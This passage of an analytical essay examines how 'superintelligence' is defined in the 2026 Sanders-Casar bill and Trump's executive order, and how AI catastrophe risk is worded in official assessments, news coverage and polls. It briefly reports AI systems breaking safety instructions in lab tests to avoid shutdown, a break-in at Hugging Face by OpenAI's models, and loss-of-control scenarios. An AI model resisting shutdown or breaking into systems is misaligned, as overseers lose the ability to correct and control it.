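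Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. It would also direct the US government to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

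The sponsors' descriptions of the limit differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story by Cappelletti (2026), likewise reports a definition of AI that "exceeds" human ability.

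The choice between "match" and "exceed" could determine whether the ban covers models already on sale. AI systems have scored at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and matched expert virologists on a laboratory test. A prosecutor could argue that such a system matches people across a broad range of tasks, but would struggle to show that it outperforms all humans at essentially everything.

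The bill also bans "precursors", and this part drew the sharpest criticism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor characteristic is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. These include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they warned that today's models can already do both. Reason argued that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already use.

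Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for new regulators, but its argument is based on the sponsors' words. The sponsors could answer that a court might read "automate the process" as automating all of it, which would exempt models that still need human researchers. They could also accept the criticism, since they want to stop advanced development anyway. But a pause ends when the new department has written its rules, whereas classing a model as a precursor would prohibit it outright.

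Banning precursors makes sense because a limit that developers discover only after they have built superintelligence comes too late. An earlier limit gives a margin of safety, but it also catches more systems that may be harmless. The phrase "could lead to" doesn't specify how large that margin should be. The penalties are much clearer. A person faces up to 20 years in prison, and a company faces dissolution, a "corporate death penalty". This bill attaches severe penalties to a limit that people can read in very different ways, whereas California's SB 53 specifies an exact amount of harm and has mild penalties.

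The bill also divided people who had supported a less specific limit. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the red-lines call, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought Republicans might support it. That would be a narrower target, but the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

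President Trump gave "superintelligence" a different meaning. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he planned to rename AI, according to Kitson's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* (2026). On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Inside the Suits points out in *The government stops saying AI* (2026) that the order defines the new term by referring to the existing definition of AI, so "Super Intelligence" could now cover a spam filter.

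| Who is defining it | What counts as superintelligence | Does an AI that equals people at many tasks, but surpasses the best at few, count? |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2025 call | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders and Casar, in their summary | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Yes |
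| Sanders's office, in a statement | AI that surpasses human intelligence, or could overthrow governments | Probably not |
| Trump's executive order | Anything that is already AI in law | Yes |

The order doesn't widen the proposed ban, because the bill has its own definition of superintelligence. But the order makes the word less useful as a limit in public debate. People can argue for stopping before superintelligence only if they agree that it hasn't arrived, and the government now uses the word for software that Americans already have. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI", while the White House was promoting "super intelligence" through a competition for children.

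Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If Congress adopted a definition as broad as the order's, a later treaty or law against "superintelligence" would have to redefine the word or risk banning all AI.

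## Probability statements about AI catastrophe and how the public hears them, 2024 to 2026

Two official scientific assessments of AI came out in 2026, and governments may come to use them much as they use the IPCC's climate reports. Neither has a fixed scale for rating how likely an outcome is or how good the evidence for it is.

### Two assessments without a scale

The first assessment originated at the Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The UN General Assembly set up a separate panel of 40 experts in 2025. The panel published its first findings in July 2026 as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

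In both cases the experts controlled the text, so no delegation could delay a sentence by demanding a calibrated term, as the Saudi delegation did at the IPCC. But nobody required the experts to use calibrated terms either.

Bengio and colleagues define "phishing" and "hallucination" in their long glossary, but not "likely", "plausible" or "confidence". They define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", so a reader needs both to judge a risk. For loss of control, they describe the severity, reporting that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, but they give no probability. They write that expert opinion "varies greatly", with some experts finding such scenarios implausible and others finding them likely enough to deserve attention.

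They also define the event in two ways. In the main text, people have lost control when regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The glossary requires only "no clear path to regaining control", which could include a crisis that people eventually resolve at moderate cost. An expert could reasonably give a higher probability to the event as the glossary defines it.

The same word, "plausible", is used for four scenarios for AI in 2030, which range from a standstill to systems that match people at cognitive work, and for the view that AI could cause human extinction. A minister can infer from this that none of these possibilities is absurd, but can't tell which to prepare for first.

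Studies do report numbers for narrower questions. One study makes clear who gave each estimate and on what assumption. It asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

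Another forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems on a mathematics test called FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported a top score of 88% on a version of the test that also includes harder problems. The forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of progress. Anyone could see this because they had given a number and a date, whereas no event could show in the same way that "plausible" was the wrong word.

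The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not define "catastrophic". Its first example is malicious use of AI by private individuals, in fields from fraud to biotechnology, so one reader may imagine a wave of bank scams and another a pandemic. Sherman Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and the panel may be using "may" the same way. But it also writes that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits", and readers cannot tell from the wording whether the benefits are more likely than the catastrophe.

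The panel's closest equivalent to a confidence scale is a list of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The list includes the use of AI by terrorists and other private groups to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, although the panel writes elsewhere that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Since the list only gives examples, the omission doesn't show that the panel is confident about loss of control.

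### From the UN report to a headline

The panel writes that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," and that evidence is accumulating of cases where they already do. The claim concerns a fairly specific behaviour, and the panel cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The United Nations (2026) press release for the 1 July launch includes a much broader statement by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and led the February assessment. He said science could not guarantee that, as AI's capabilities increase, it "will not cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users. UN News' *‘The science is here’* printed both statements and attributed each correctly.

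In *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, an article published a week later on the technology site eWeek, Shein (2026) presented the lack of a guarantee against catastrophe as the assessment's own conclusion.

| Source | What might happen | Condition or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's report | AI agents violate instructions | Some already do |
| Bengio, at the launch | AI causes catastrophic harm | As capabilities continue to increase |
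| eWeek's headline | AI causes catastrophic harm | None |

The stated harm grew at the first step, and the second step left out the condition. Someone who sees only the headline could think it is about the chatbots people use today.

The headline is close to the panel's views, since "could cause" is close to "may lead to", and Shein quotes Bengio accurately further down. Attributing Bengio's statement to the panel still matters, because its members affirmed their broad agreement with the report, but nothing indicates that all 40 agreed to his sentence.

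Bengio's statement also conveys less than it seems to, because if nobody can guarantee that something won't happen, its probability could still be anything above zero. Two people could both agree with the statement even if one put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion and the other at nine in ten. Aviation regulators can't guarantee that an aircraft won't fail either, so they limit the probability of failure. The report's sentence about agents is more informative because it comes with evidence that the behaviour has happened.

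The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said in the press release that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". The IPCC leaves it to governments to judge whether a risk is too high. The UN panel is also supposed to avoid prescribing policy, but its co-chairs were giving their own views. UN News then reported Ressa as saying that the risks were "already" too high, though her statement does not include that word.

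Vague wording can also reach the public unchanged. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened with the February assessment's finding that the trajectory of AI remains "deeply uncertain". The quotation is accurate, but readers can't tell from it how large any risk is. Exact figures can still be distorted, as Anthropic found when headlines treated the 50-casualty threshold in its draft bill as a permitted death toll.

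### The proposal to borrow the IPCC's terms

*AIS terminology proposal* (Egg Syntax, August 2024) recommended that AI safety researchers adopt standard terms for ranges of probability, especially when writing for the public about risk. Egg Syntax suggested the IPCC's terms as the default because they were already well known, which made them a natural focal point, and because scientists had used them for decades on a subject as controversial as AI. Egg Syntax suspected that most people who disagree with researchers about AI risk are honestly confused, and that clearer language would help them.

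Decades of use are limited evidence that readers understand probability terms as defined. In Budescu's 24-country experiment, most answers fell outside the IPCC's ranges even when participants had a table of them. One reader of the proposal suggested printing the range in brackets after each term. This helped in that experiment, but most answers still fell outside the ranges.

Choosing a scale also means deciding whether its ranges should overlap. The IPCC's ranges do, while those of the American and British intelligence scales don't. The table applies all three scales to the two research-speed estimates and the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts. Where more than one IPCC term fits, it uses the narrowest.

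| Estimate | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years of AI progress in two: experts, 20% | Unlikely | On the border of "very unlikely" and "unlikely" | Highly unlikely |
| The same: superforecasters, 8% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | No term |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100: experts, 3% | Extremely unlikely | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| The same: superforecasters, 0.38% | Exceptionally unlikely | Below the scale | Remote chance |

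With overlapping ranges, an author could truthfully call both extinction estimates "extremely unlikely" and hide an eightfold disagreement. Separate ranges allow at most one term for each estimate, but a small change near a border can change the term. The British ranges also have gaps between them, so a small change can leave an estimate with no term.

According to *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, a Canadian climate assessment that uses the IPCC's likelihood terms treats the borders between them as "fuzzy". An author therefore doesn't have to worry about the difference between 32% and 34%, but readers find it harder to say that the author chose the wrong term.

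Egg Syntax thought the best objection to the IPCC's likelihood terms was that they are too coarse for very small risks, but replied that such risks probably need actual numbers anyway.

The IPCC's terms for probabilities may mislead in another way when the risk is larger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If he meant 15%, the term would be "unlikely", which tends to make readers think about why something won't happen. An official who heard that human extinction was "unlikely" within a decade might well worry less about it.

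### Calibration without a long record

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many events. Suppose a panel calls 50 developments "very unlikely", meaning no more than 10%. At most about five should happen. If 12 do, the panel is almost certainly overconfident, because luck alone would produce a result that bad less than 1% of the time if the developments were independent.

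Researchers can run such checks on test scores, cyberattacks and other events that resolve within a few years, but not on extinction. Climate scientists can't yet check their forecasts for 2100 either, but they have long temperature records and many models built on the same physics. AI researchers have no comparable models of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues listed detailed threat modelling and estimates of uncertainty among the main gaps in research on loss of control.

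The IPCC's full rules probably would not have allowed a likelihood term for loss of control, because such terms require high confidence. The evidence is limited and the experts disagree, so the rules would call for a statement of evidence and agreement, and perhaps a low level of confidence. Researchers who borrow the likelihood terms without the confidence scale would lose the IPCC's safeguard against putting a precise label on a guess.

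This is a good argument for stating confidence alone. A number can make an opinion look like a measurement, and an average can hide two incompatible views among experts. RAND's team declined to rank global catastrophic risks by probability for similar reasons.

But in the climate experiments, readers who got no number supplied their own, which were often far from what the authors meant. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on safety before the evidence is in. Both assessments call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may mean acting too late.

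Even a rough probability can settle some questions that the word "may" leaves open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, the sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, which averages about 1 in 63,000 a year. Nearly everyone would die in such a catastrophe, so the figure implies a personal risk about 16 times the 1 in a million that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable. The sceptics' median could be badly wrong, but someone who accepts it can't also call the risk negligible by that standard.

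Probability estimates can also show where people disagree. Bengio and colleagues identify three things that would have to be true for a loss of control: AI systems become capable enough, they tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they can do so. Someone who gives each step a 58% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of about 20%, the median of the worried group in the 2024 study. Someone who gives each step 10.6% gets the sceptics' 0.12%. The two people differ only about fivefold on each step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. Looking for evidence about a single step is more promising than arguing over the total.

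An assessment could report both of the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction and say that the evidence is limited and agreement is low. Bengio and colleagues already did much the same for the speed of AI research, reporting two groups' estimates without endorsing either. Estimates of catastrophe would attract more attention, and journalists might quote only the higher figure. That seems less risky than leaving readers to guess what "may" means, because a critic can check a misquoted number against the source.

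### What polls measure

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports this figure and compares five surveys, finding more negative than positive views in each.

YouGov had asked a similar question in April 2023, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned, 27 points fewer than in the later poll. Some of the increase is probably real, since AI improved enormously in those three years. But some may come from the wording, because something can threaten human survival without ending the human race, and "could" is a weaker claim than "will". The two organisations also recruit their respondents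 differently. Measuring how much opinion had moved would require asking the same question again in the same way.

Neither question measures how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone could have good reason to be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Someone who answers "not concerned" may think the chance is tiny or that nothing can be done. We therefore can't tell from the 73% whether the public's estimate of the risk is higher or lower than the experts'.

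Other polls cover AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, half of Americans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, and 10% said more excited than concerned. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People might give these answers because they fear for their jobs, their children or the truthfulness of the news, so the results are poor evidence of what they think about catastrophe.

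### Experiments on the wording

The most relevant large study varied the subject of its messages, not their precision. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias. People remained much more worried about the immediate harms.

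This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems. It doesn't show what readers think a phrase like "catastrophic risk" means, or whether a number would change their minds. The rise in the Harvard audience's estimates after a talk on AI risk doesn't show this either, because there was no comparison group and the audience gave estimates only before and after the whole talk.

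No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a vague statement about AI catastrophe or a probability, then measured how likely they think the catastrophe is. Nor does anyone seem to have tested how many deaths people have in mind when they read that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The climate experiments suggest that readers would disagree widely about both the likelihood and the number of deaths, but those results might not carry over, because people have stronger images of killer robots than of Atlantic currents.

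Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show one group the UN panel's sentence about agents, a second group Bengio's sentence and a third the eWeek headline, then ask each person for a probability, a date and a number of deaths. If the probability estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference between two groups' averages. A fourth group could read the forecasters' actual figures, to test whether readers interpret numbers more consistently or misread them too.
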